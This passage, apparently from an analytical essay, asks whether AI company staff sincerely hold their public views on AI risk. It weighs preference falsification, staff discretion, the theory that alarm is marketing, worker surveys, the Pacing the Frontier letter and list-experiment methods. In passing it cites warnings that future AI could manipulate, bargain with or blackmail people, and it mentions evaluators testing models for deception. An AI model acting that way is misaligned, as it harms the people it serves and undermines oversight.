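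In the November sequel, Amodei says Anthropic was founded on the idea that its existence could lower the overall risk. He expects rivals to copy its careful practices, which he calls a "race to the top", and he calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". These views are close to the engineer's, without her percentages. Leahy and Alfour claimed that many company leaders privately favour a stop and keep quiet about it. If Amodei were one of them, he would be falsifying his preference, since he has said the opposite in writing.

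thezvi objects that a company racing to the top also draws others into racing to superintelligence. Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can pull others upward to some extent without leading. In the engineer's terms, they are arguing about whether the 17 should be a 21. One of them is wrong, but neither has to be insincere.

He also faces little of the pressure that his staff do, because a chief executive largely decides which opinions are safe to express at his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI had helped to word the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow development. Employees who call for a coordinated slowdown may well mean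 it, but by the autumn of 2026 they were no longer risking much by saying so.

### Silence as a professional duty

Selection and second-best reasoning explain why staff might sincerely praise a plan. Many say nothing about it, and that can be innocent too. Suppose the engineer's team spends a month arguing over whether to release a model. Her colleagues speak frankly in those meetings partly because they trust each other not to repeat what was said. If she described on a podcast who lost the argument, they would be less frank at the next meeting. Keeping quiet is part of doing the job well, as it is for civil servants and lawyers, and it may improve the decision.

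If discretion is the reason for staff's silence, it should cover praise as well as criticism. An engineer who tells an audience that the release debate was thorough and careful cannot fairly call it confidential when someone asks who objected. Discretion also doesn't explain what Coxon says about his former superiors. He says that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting to fear in private, but moderating one's own opinion for a newspaper doesn't protect colleagues or secrets. If Coxon is right, and Marks is right that senior staff are the most worried, then the people journalists quote most often understate their worries the most.

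The main objection to discretion is that outsiders take silence for assent. Suppose 100 staff split evenly over a plan. Twenty of the supporters give talks about it, while all fifty doubters treat the internal argument as confidential. The public hears twenty people in favour and none against. Nobody has said anything false, and perhaps nobody was afraid, but the public is as badly misinformed as if the doubters had lied. The staff who signed the 2024 "right to warn" letter also complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", in a passage quoted in Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. The companies wrote these agreements and are protected by them, which makes the agreements a less persuasive reason for staff to stay silent.

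Companies can reduce the damage by letting readers know when information has been withheld. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, put a team of six inside the company for four months. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Readers then at least know that something is missing, a warning that ordinary safety reports lack. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

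### Criticising one's own employer

Staff can be frank about the risk from AI and still be guarded about their employer's plan. Hubinger went further than most current employees. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence, and that it was unclear whether one was on the way. He leads alignment research there, so he was partly reporting on his own work. But he did not say that Anthropic should do anything differently. Wang wrote that no viable scientific plan exists, without singling out any company.

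OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was similarly careful. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail* quotes a September post in which he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. That includes OpenAI, but the words "for much longer" allow that its scaling at the time was still responsible. The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’* also reports him saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary.

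Most of those who have said outright that their company is behaving badly, such as Coxon and Robinson, were leaving it. This pattern would appear if people who reach that conclusion resign, if staff think they owe their employer loyalty while it pays them, or if they are afraid to speak out.

Specific disputes could help to separate these explanations. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would lapse after 45 days. Someone who puts the risk at 17 per cent with a race and 8 per cent with a slowdown has an obvious reason to want a stronger power to halt training, but she might also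 sincerely fear that officials would abuse it. If Anthropic's staff argued about the bill under their own names, outsiders would learn more about their view of the company's strategy than from another estimate of extinction risk.

In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores accuses technology firms of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. The lobbying is a reason to doubt OpenAI's public position, but a much weaker reason to doubt the sincerity of an employee who had no say in it.

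Some current staff do criticise their executives, but anonymously. *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*, a Tom's Hardware article, draws on an Axios report with more than two dozen sources. It says that multiple employees of frontier companies fear their executives will put profit before safety, and think they have lost touch with how serious the risks are. Selection cannot explain these employees, since they have not left, and discretion doesn't explain them well, since they talked to a reporter. They may be few, but they made criticisms of their bosses that Hubinger, Wang and Pachocki did not include in their posts.

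## The view that staff hide scepticism rather than fear

Some staff may say that AI might kill everyone because their colleagues expect them to say so, while privately thinking that their employers exaggerate the danger or what the technology can do. If so, outsiders who rely on public statements will overestimate how frightened staff are.

Kuran's theory allows for hidden scepticism as easily as hidden fear. The reputational benefit of stating a view depends on what the audience rewards, and the theory doesn't specify what that is. Suppose the engineer moves to a company where colleagues often discuss catastrophe. She privately puts the chance of it at 1 per cent but says 10 when someone asks, because a low number would make her look naive. She can exaggerate with little loss of integrity, since these estimates are so vague that she can tell herself 10 is within her range.

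Staff are most likely to hide scepticism at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a company built around the fear that AI could end humanity. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a Washington Post account of how Amodei leads his staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks, which have established a "constellation of beliefs". New staff can therefore easily work out which opinions are welcome.

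Elsewhere, excitement about AI may be the welcome opinion. In *The Majority AI View* (2025), the technology writer Anil Dash claims that most engineers and product managers in the wider industry find AI useful but absurdly over-hyped. He says they keep quiet because they fear their careers will suffer if they don't seem to be "uncritical AI cheerleaders".

### The case that alarm is good for business

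David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, has long accused Anthropic of using fear for gain. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, collects his remarks. In May 2025 he said Amodei kept making headlines with "the most sensationalist version" of legitimate concerns. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry getting rules written in its own favour.

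One way alarm could help a company is by making its product seem powerful. An AI thought capable of overthrowing humanity would also seem capable of routine office work. In September 2026, with Anthropic about to sell shares to the public for the first time, The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* argued that such talk "excites investors". Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* reports a widespread suspicion that the forecasts are "backdoor assurances of AI potency". The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* recalls a loose precedent from 2019, when OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model as too dangerous, then released it without any disaster, having made people more curious about its work.

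Alarm could also lead to rules that shut out competitors. Suppose compulsory safety tests cost $100 million a year. A company with sales of $50 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $50 million could not afford them. In August 2026 Sacks compared Amodei's proposed system of pre-release testing to a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted "pure regulatory capture".

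Coxon's resignation in September made the charge much more prominent. Elon Musk posted that the public reaction was the result of a long-prepared "psy op" (quoted in Ough, 2026, *Welcome to the AI doom wars*). He was replying to Parker Thayer, a researcher who found that people worried about extinction had spread Coxon's posts within minutes. Thayer said these people belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund much of the work on extinction risk, also invested in Anthropic. After the share sale in November, Wilcox added that a communications firm had been seeking interviews for Coxon (2026, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*).

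Some people who suspect a commercial motive still think the alarm is partly sincere. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* attributes the executives' warnings to "some legitimate concern but also financial self-interest". It points out that a slower pace would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres.

The claim is more plausible if it doesn't assume that anyone planned a deception. If alarm about AI attracts investors, recruits and political influence, then companies that express it will grow, and their managers will tend to promote people who express it well. Staff with doubts will then learn to act as if they agree.

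A company can profit from its employees' alarm even if all of them sincerely feel it. It only has to hire alarmed people and let them talk. Evidence that the warnings benefit Anthropic therefore would not establish whether its staff believe them.

### Who plays the danger down, and who pays for warning

Many of the largest technology firms say the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has called claims that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense", according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047,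 a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models.

This is a good reply to the idea that the whole industry sells itself through fear. It is a weaker reply to the charge against Anthropic, because a company known for caution might gain from a slowdown. Nvidia would be hurt by one, since it wants as many customers as possible to buy chips.

The founders' early statements are harder to explain as marketing. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* points out that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before he worked in technology. Altman called it probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival ten months before he started OpenAI. Musk said in 2014 that "we are summoning the demon", which is hard to reconcile with his talk of a psy op, and within days of that remark he backed Amodei's call for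 a slower pace. These records are good evidence that the founders once believed their warnings, but much weaker evidence of what an engineer believes who joined in 2025, when alarm was already the company's official opinion.

People with no stake in the companies are worried too. Astral Codex Ten cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

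Some staff who warn also pay for it. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity, according to Astral Codex Ten, and his message was that Anthropic behaves irresponsibly, which is a strange advertisement for Anthropic. Professional help with publicity doesn't make him insincere, since people who believe something also want an audience for it. The cost is less clear for those who stay. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a public-relations blunder or a deliberate piece of fear marketing, and nobody has shown that it harmed his career. (A warning that an employer rewards is also weaker evidence of what the speaker thinks.)

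Anthropic's share prospectus is ambiguous in a similar way. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus warns investors the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* had reported beforehand that it would list public fear of AI as a key risk to the business. A company that relied on fear to sell its products would be unlikely to call that fear a liability, but the law requires companies to disclose risks, and most list many. The danger is also part of the company's pitch to investors. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the founders telling shareholders that they started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

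A similar argument arose over Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected companies because of its hacking abilities. Wiblin called the decision costly, estimating that a general release could raise annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* replies that Anthropic may have been building excitement for an unfinished product before selling shares. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluator METR reported that an early version of Mythos reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. That makes an empty boast unlikely, but it doesn't establish why Anthropic held the model back.

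Amodei answers the charge by saying that his concerns are genuine. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he says people can already verify some of the company's claims, while others depend on the future. But whether the claims turn out to be right would not prove whether he was sincere in making them.

Some of the harshest sceptics of the danger also reject the marketing theory. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has "zero concerns" about extinction. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he calls Amodei "completely deluded" and the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Cal Newport, a computer scientist, is less consistent. In *Dear AI Companies*, he accuses the companies of "doom trolling" and calls it "a choice". But in *Superintelligence is a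 fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he blames their "ideological commitments to superintelligence", which suggests he thinks they believe what they say.

### What a sceptical employee might be hiding

An employee who privately disagrees with the alarm might doubt that very advanced AI is near, doubt that it is dangerous, or accept that it is dangerous but not care much.

Dash gives the most direct testimony that people conceal doubts about the technology. He says "virtually 100%" of the technology experts he talks to think companies over-hype it. But people who agree with him are more likely to confide in him, and he describes the industry at large and identifies no one at a frontier laboratory. An anonymous survey asking AI workers whether their employer's claims are overstated would be better evidence. Someone can also think today's products are oversold and still expect superintelligence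 in five years. Axios describes people inside the laboratories who work with unreleased models every week and regard the coming upheaval as "a clear reality, not hype".

There is less evidence that staff hide doubts about the danger of AI than that they hide fear of it. LeCun had little need to hide his doubts at Meta, where the chief executive shared them. At Anthropic such doubts would be less welcome. The company says its employees hold a diverse range of views, according to Forlini, but the private views that leak are mostly fearful. Isaac and Conger, in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution*, describe a group chat in which an Anthropic employee wrote of Coxon's warning, "It's what we've all been saying." Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues were thinking of buying rural property in case of unrest. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff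 at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have sought counselling or taken time off, which few people would do to impress their managers, because they fear their work could cause serious harm.

The group chat is weaker evidence than it looks, because colleagues were reading it and an employee who found Coxon ridiculous had good reason not to say so there. Former employees could speak more freely, and one who had moved to Nvidia would probably win approval there by saying that everyone at Anthropic was pretending. Yet Sacks, Musk and Thayer, in the remarks quoted above, argue from who benefits from the alarm and cite no former employee who says this. The best-known leavers, such as Coxon and Kokotajlo, say the danger is real. Journalists may find them more interesting than someone who left because AI seemed dull, so the lack of former employees describing a pretence is only modest evidence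 against hidden scepticism.

An indifferent employee might accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe because she wants to be rich or to see what happens. Almost any audience would think badly of her for saying this. Staff who hold this view would therefore hide it at every company, which makes it very hard to detect.

The available evidence is second-hand and concerns powerful people, not ordinary staff. Page Hedley, a policy adviser at OpenAI in 2017, recalled presenting its executives with ways to avoid an AI arms race. In his account, which Astral Codex Ten quotes from The New Yorker, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to "How do we win?" Google's co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed in private efforts to prevent extinction as "sentimental nonsense". Zeteo calls it "capitalist nihilism" that people like Hubinger keep building something they think might kill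 everyone. But Hubinger may stay because, like Nanda, he thinks his own work reduces the risk.

### Which way the gap should run

If staff adjust what they say to their audience, some will hide scepticism at companies where colleagues prize caution, and some will hide fear at companies where colleagues prize speed. The direction of the gap between public and private views should then differ between companies, whereas under the other explanations it should be the same everywhere.

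| Explanation | Stated risk where caution is prized | Stated risk where speed is prized |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hide fear | Below private estimate | Below private estimate |
| Staff mean what they say | Equal to private estimate | Equal to private estimate |
| Alarm is marketing across the industry | Above private estimate | Above private estimate |
| Staff follow their audience | Above private estimate | Below private estimate |

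The direction could also change within a single company or day. The engineer might give safety researchers an estimate of 10 per cent in the morning and reassure a large customer in the afternoon.

Comparing public statements alone can't test this view. Suppose staff at a cautious company publicly put the risk at 15 per cent on average, and staff at a fast-moving one put it at 3 per cent. They could all be sincere, because each company attracts people who share its outlook. But if both groups privately average 8 per cent, the cautious company's staff are exaggerating by 7 points and the other company's are understating by 5. If a survey pooled the two workforces and they were equally large, the public average would be 9 per cent and the private average 8, so there would appear to be almost no gap even though both groups were misstating their views.

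Nobody seems to have published public and private estimates from the same staff, broken down by company. The closest comparison is between official documents. According to Mint, Anthropic devotes 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risk factors, or 28 per cent, while SpaceX, which owns xAI, devotes 38 of more than 250, or at most 15 per cent. This comparison is limited because SpaceX also launches rockets, and because company filings don't show what engineers privately think. Isaac and Conger say that researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google reacted to Coxon much as Anthropic's staff did. This suggests that some fear exists at companies with quite different reputations, but Isaac and Conger give no numbers for any company.

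People who change audiences offer another, rougher test. After leaving OpenAI to found a non-profit, Paul Christiano put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at about 50/50. His public warning on joining OpenAI's board in September 2026 was still grave, so he doesn't seem to have softened his message much for the new audience. Altman's tone has varied more. In 2023 he said "we face existential risk", but that November he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct. The two statements are consistent, since a risk worth worrying about may still be unlikely. But he chose which to emphasise, and his private estimate is unknown.

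## What anonymous surveys and anonymous signatures show

The best way to measure a gap between public and private views would be to ask two similar groups of staff the same question, publishing one group's answers under their names and making the other group's untraceable. None of the surveys described below did this, and if anyone has published such a study of laboratory staff, it is not well known.

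Suppose a researcher splits 400 engineers at random and asks all of them whether their employer's plan is sound. These results are invented:

| Answer | Untraceable (200 people) | Published with name (200 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is sound | 120 | 130 |
| The plan is unsound | 80 | 20 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 50 |

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about 80 people in the named group should also think the plan is unsound, but only 20 say so. In that group, 130 people endorse the plan and only about 120 should believe in it, so at least 10 have endorsed a plan they reject. The number is higher if any sincere supporters declined to answer. The design can therefore separate preference falsification from self-censorship, although the researcher would want larger groups before trusting a difference as small as ten people.

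An anonymous survey alone shows only what staff say when their answers can't be traced to them. If it finds a lot of alarm, staff may be hiding that alarm in public, or they may be expressing it online under their own names, as Hubinger and others did in September 2026.

### Silence in meetings

In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a commercial firm, produced survey figures on AI workers who keep quiet about their concerns. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82 per cent of those surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. For 54 per cent, this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent feared losing equity or vesting. If those are percentages of the people who had stayed silent, about a third of the whole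 sample gave each reason.

It is not clear how many people answered, how the agency found them or whether it checked where they worked. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than laboratory staff. It includes people at firms that add chatbots to accounting software, who may outnumber Anthropic staff in a sample like this. An agency also gets more publicity from a startling number, which is a reason to want these details before relying on the result.

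The survey question covered any "safety, capability, or accuracy" concern, although headlines about the survey mention safety. Someone who didn't object when a colleague exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy on a slide could truthfully answer yes.

The question is also about whether something has ever happened, and rare events become likely over enough meetings. If everyone in a workforce had a 1 per cent chance of holding back in any meeting, then after 170 meetings about 82 per cent of them would have held back at least once, and 51 per cent more than once. These figures are close to Movchan's results, even though everyone in the example speaks freely 99 per cent of the time. The real workforce could be far more frightened than that, but we can't tell from the two percentages. It would have been more useful to ask respondents about their most recent concern and whether they raised it.

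The reasons people gave are more informative than the 82 per cent figure because they concern pressure directly. Fear of a blacklist can silence people whether or not one exists. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. Sayidali and her co-authors, who want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company learns from it. An engineer who saw this happen might stay quiet even if OpenAI's account is true.

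Movchan also asked about hidden scepticism, and nearly one in four respondents thought their company overstated what its AI could do. This is far below the "virtually 100%" that Dash reported among technology experts, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because someone can think the industry's claims are inflated but her own employer's are fair.

Finally, 72 per cent said they would personally support a pause on AI capabilities. This would be important if it held for laboratory staff, but someone could say yes and still support her employer's plan if she meant a pause by every company. There is also no matching figure for what the same people say publicly, so the survey can't establish that the 72 per cent are hiding their views.

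### Checking who answers without learning who they are

In 2026 the whistleblower charity AIWI worked with Coventry University to design a survey that is much better aimed at laboratory staff. The university's ethics board approved the questions. Anyone employed at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The core survey takes five minutes, with an optional ten-minute extension. The questions cover which concerns staff are aware of, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies assess concerns and which channels they use. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. AIWI plans to publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

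In the invitation, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" (metadata here means information about a response, such as when and where it was sent from). But in explaining how it will check that respondents work at the laboratories, AIWI says "We monitor metadata on survey completion" and adds that it looks for odd patterns in how people move through the pages. Both statements may be true if AIWI means different things by "metadata", since timing how long someone takes is much less intrusive than recording her internet address. But an engineer who fears exposure must decide whether to trust AIWI before she answers, and the apparent contradiction may well stop her.

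AIWI has good reason to check that respondents are real employees. Suppose 100 employees respond and 30 say they fear retaliation. If 25 outsiders who dislike AI companies also respond and all claim to be afraid, the figure rises from 30 to 44 per cent. AIWI's other safeguards include trivia questions that only insiders should be able to answer, a search for contradictory responses, and recruitment routes that give some indication of who a respondent is. The recruitment routes are the most convincing check, but also the most worrying for respondents who want to stay anonymous.

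One remedy is to split the work between two organisations. The first, which staff would need to trust, could confirm that each person works at a laboratory and give them a random code. The second would collect the answers and see only the codes. Staff would still have to believe that the two never compare records.

People with something to report are the most likely to answer, as with Gladstone's interviews. AIWI has also said it will not compare or rank companies. This removes one motive for employees to make their employer look good, but it means the published results probably won't show whether staff hide fear at some companies and scepticism at others.

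An earlier AIWI survey, described in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, suggests that uncertainty can keep staff silent even without pressure. About half of the respondents weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern, and most did not know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy. Employees who are unsure what they have seen might say nothing even anonymously.

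### Earlier surveys of experts

In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) invited 92 experts from laboratories, universities and civil society to rate their agreement that AGI companies should adopt each of 50 practices, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports the 51 responses. Laboratory staff averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Almost everyone wanted companies to assess risks before releasing a model and to let outsiders audit it. Pausing development when a model proves dangerous enough ranked 16th by average agreement, and releasing models in stages ranked 34th, though respondents still favoured staged release on the whole.

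The researchers kept individual answers confidential, so the results are some evidence against the idea that laboratory staff privately scorn the safety measures their employers advertise. But the researchers chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, and such people were likely to favour safety measures anyway. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named publicly as participants, twelve gave a laboratory as their employer. Eleven were at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

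The wording also limits what one can conclude, because respondents rated what companies should do. An engineer could strongly agree that her employer should commission outside audits while believing that it never will, or that audits won't be enough. To detect hidden doubts about strategy, Schuett and colleagues would have had to ask whether the companies' plans were likely to work.

Wording also greatly affects surveys about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* sorted the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers by topic and found that most were not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. Deliberate misuse by members of the public or criminals came up in 10.6 per cent of the responses. This is compatible with the survey that Astral Codex Ten cites, in which over half of the researchers put the chance of a permanent catastrophe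 at 10 per cent or more. A researcher may give that figure when asked for a number but still think first of fraud when asked what worries her. If laboratory staff answered one of these questions for a journalist and the other in an anonymous survey, they would appear to be falsifying their views even if attribution made no difference to them. A fair test has to use the same wording for named and untraceable answers.

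AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, asked alignment researchers for their own opinions and for their guesses about what others in the field thought (*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, 2024). Some of the guesses were far off. Asking both questions is the right method for finding pluralistic ignorance, but it doesn't test for preference falsification. Many alignment researchers also work outside the large companies, but a laboratory could ask its own staff the same two questions.

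### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The largest collection of named and anonymous statements by laboratory staff is the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,134 employees of AI companies signed on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They worried that AI systems could speed up AI research until nobody understood or controlled the results.

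The signatories included two chief executives, Amodei and Inherent's Tantum Collins, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also officially endorsed the letter, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the list passed 1,200 names the next day.

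On the first day, 267 of the signatories, or 24 per cent, were anonymous. A copy of that day's list, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, posted online, gives an employer for each of them. Counting the entries by hand produces these totals:

| Employer | Signatories | Anonymous | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% |
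| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% |
| Others | 18 | 3 | 17% |

The 24 per cent is a poor measure of how many staff are too frightened to speak. An engineer at Anthropic who signed anonymously was agreeing with her chief executive and her employer's official position, so she had little to fear from her managers. She may have wanted to avoid abuse from strangers, or to keep her name out of search results when she next looks for a job. If she is in the United States on a visa, she may have been wary of a government that had opposed international rules on AI. These are all social pressures of a kind, but none suggests that she hides doubts about Anthropic.

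Official support makes the named signatures harder to interpret. At a company that has endorsed a letter, signing it by name earns approval, and a manager might notice who has not signed. Some of Anthropic's 405 named signatories could have joined in mainly for this reason. The 128 anonymous ones earned no credit with their colleagues, so each of their signatures is slightly better evidence of a sincere opinion. (They may not have been completely hidden, since the organisers would need to know who someone is to confirm where she works.)

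Only 18 per cent of Meta's signatories withheld their names, the same share as at OpenAI. If fear of the employer explained anonymity, Meta's share should have been high, because on the day its chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". But the figure is fragile, because eleven more anonymous signatures would have raised it to 30 per cent.

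The anonymous share may also be misleading, because frightened people can choose not to sign. Suppose a relaxed company has 300 employees who sign by name and 100 who sign anonymously. At a harsher company, most supporters don't trust a website to keep their identity secret, so 50 sign by name and 10 anonymously. The anonymous share is 25 per cent at the relaxed company and 17 per cent at the harsher one. Google's 35 per cent could mean that its staff were more nervous than OpenAI's, or that more of its nervous staff were willing to take part.

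The letter also gave employees no way to register opposition, either by name or anonymously. Those who thought the idea foolish and those who thought the letter far too weak are both missing from the list of signatories, along with everyone who was on holiday or never saw it.

### How much a signature reveals

The letter's request was modest enough that people with very different opinions could sign it. Seventy signers left public comments, which akrolsmir also copied. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that trying to set the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called trying to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an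 insane and suicidal thing to do". David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

Peter Wildeford, who works on policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause". That may be true of them, but Clyde evidently wanted more than an option. Six of the dozen employees interviewed for The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) said that by September some AI workers were urging senior executives to pause. These accounts are hard to reconcile with Movchan's 72 per cent, because the surveys and conversations involve different people, months and meanings of "pause".

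Jacob Coxon also signed by name, about six weeks before he resigned in protest. On the list, his signature looks just like Amodei's. He may have become much more critical over the summer, or the letter may have been the mildest version of what he already thought. An outsider who counted signatures in July could not have told him apart from a colleague who was content with the company's plan.

Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch also signed by name while working at Google, under contracts they later objected to for forbidding criticism. The letter did not mention Google, so signing it probably didn't test the clause. Swante Scholz, also of Google, came closer to testing it by expressing worry in a comment that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe more likely. At least one current employee therefore felt able to question the effect of their employer's strategy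 under a real name, but few of the other comments, of 70 in total, were as direct about the writer's own company.

The obvious comparison is the 2024 "right to warn" letter, on which 46 per cent of the signatories were anonymous, including four of the five current employees. That letter criticised the companies, whereas two companies endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. A much larger share of staff withheld their names when their employers were the target, as Kuran's theory would predict. But the comparison is weak because it depends on five people, and everyone may have been less anxious by 2026 because most of OpenAI's exit agreements had ended.

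Several people signed partly to let each other know their views. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once staff at different laboratories, and in both China and the United States, could see that the others also wanted to slow down. Common knowledge is a remedy for pluralistic ignorance, but anonymous signatures contribute less to it than named ones. An engineer at Google who reads the list learns that 67 unnamed colleagues agree with her, but not whether any of them are on her team.

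### Hiding a view in a list

Researchers can also ask a sensitive question in a way that protects people even if somebody sees their answers. In a list experiment, they divide respondents at random and show one group, the control group, a list of harmless statements such as:

- I have published an academic paper.
- I would rather work from home.
- I have lived in more than two countries.
- I think my company holds too many meetings.

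The treatment group sees the same list with one more statement, such as "My company should stop training larger models even if its rivals carry on." Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. An engineer who answers "two" hasn't revealed which two. The researchers could therefore confirm her name and employer, which would solve much of AIWI's problem.

Suppose the control group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.2. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the extra 0.4 must come from the added statement, so about 40 per cent of the treatment group agree with it. If only 25 per cent say so when asked directly, the gap is 15 percentage points.

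This works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. An engineer who agrees with all five statements reveals her view of the extra one by answering "five", so she may say "four" instead. To make this less likely, researchers should choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject.

The larger problem is precision. Answers to the harmless statements vary a lot, and this variation hides the effect of the sensitive one. Suppose each group has 100 people and the standard deviation of their counts, a measure of how widely they spread, is 0.9. The standard error of the difference is then

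√(0.9²/100 + 0.9²/100) ≈ 0.127

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 0.25, or 25 percentage points. So the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 65 per cent. The 25 per cent who admitted the view directly falls well inside that range, which means that the apparent gap of 15 points might be nothing but luck.

More people would help, but only slowly, because halving the margin takes four times as many.

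| People in each group | 95% margin on the estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 25 points |
| 277 | 15 points |
| 622 | 10 points |
| 2,489 | 5 points |

For a margin of error of 10 points, the researchers would need 1,244 staff in total, more than signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day. Even then, they would miss a real gap of 10 points about half the time. A list experiment at one laboratory would probably detect only a very large gap unless the company encouraged everyone to take part. That encouragement might make staff question the company's motives.

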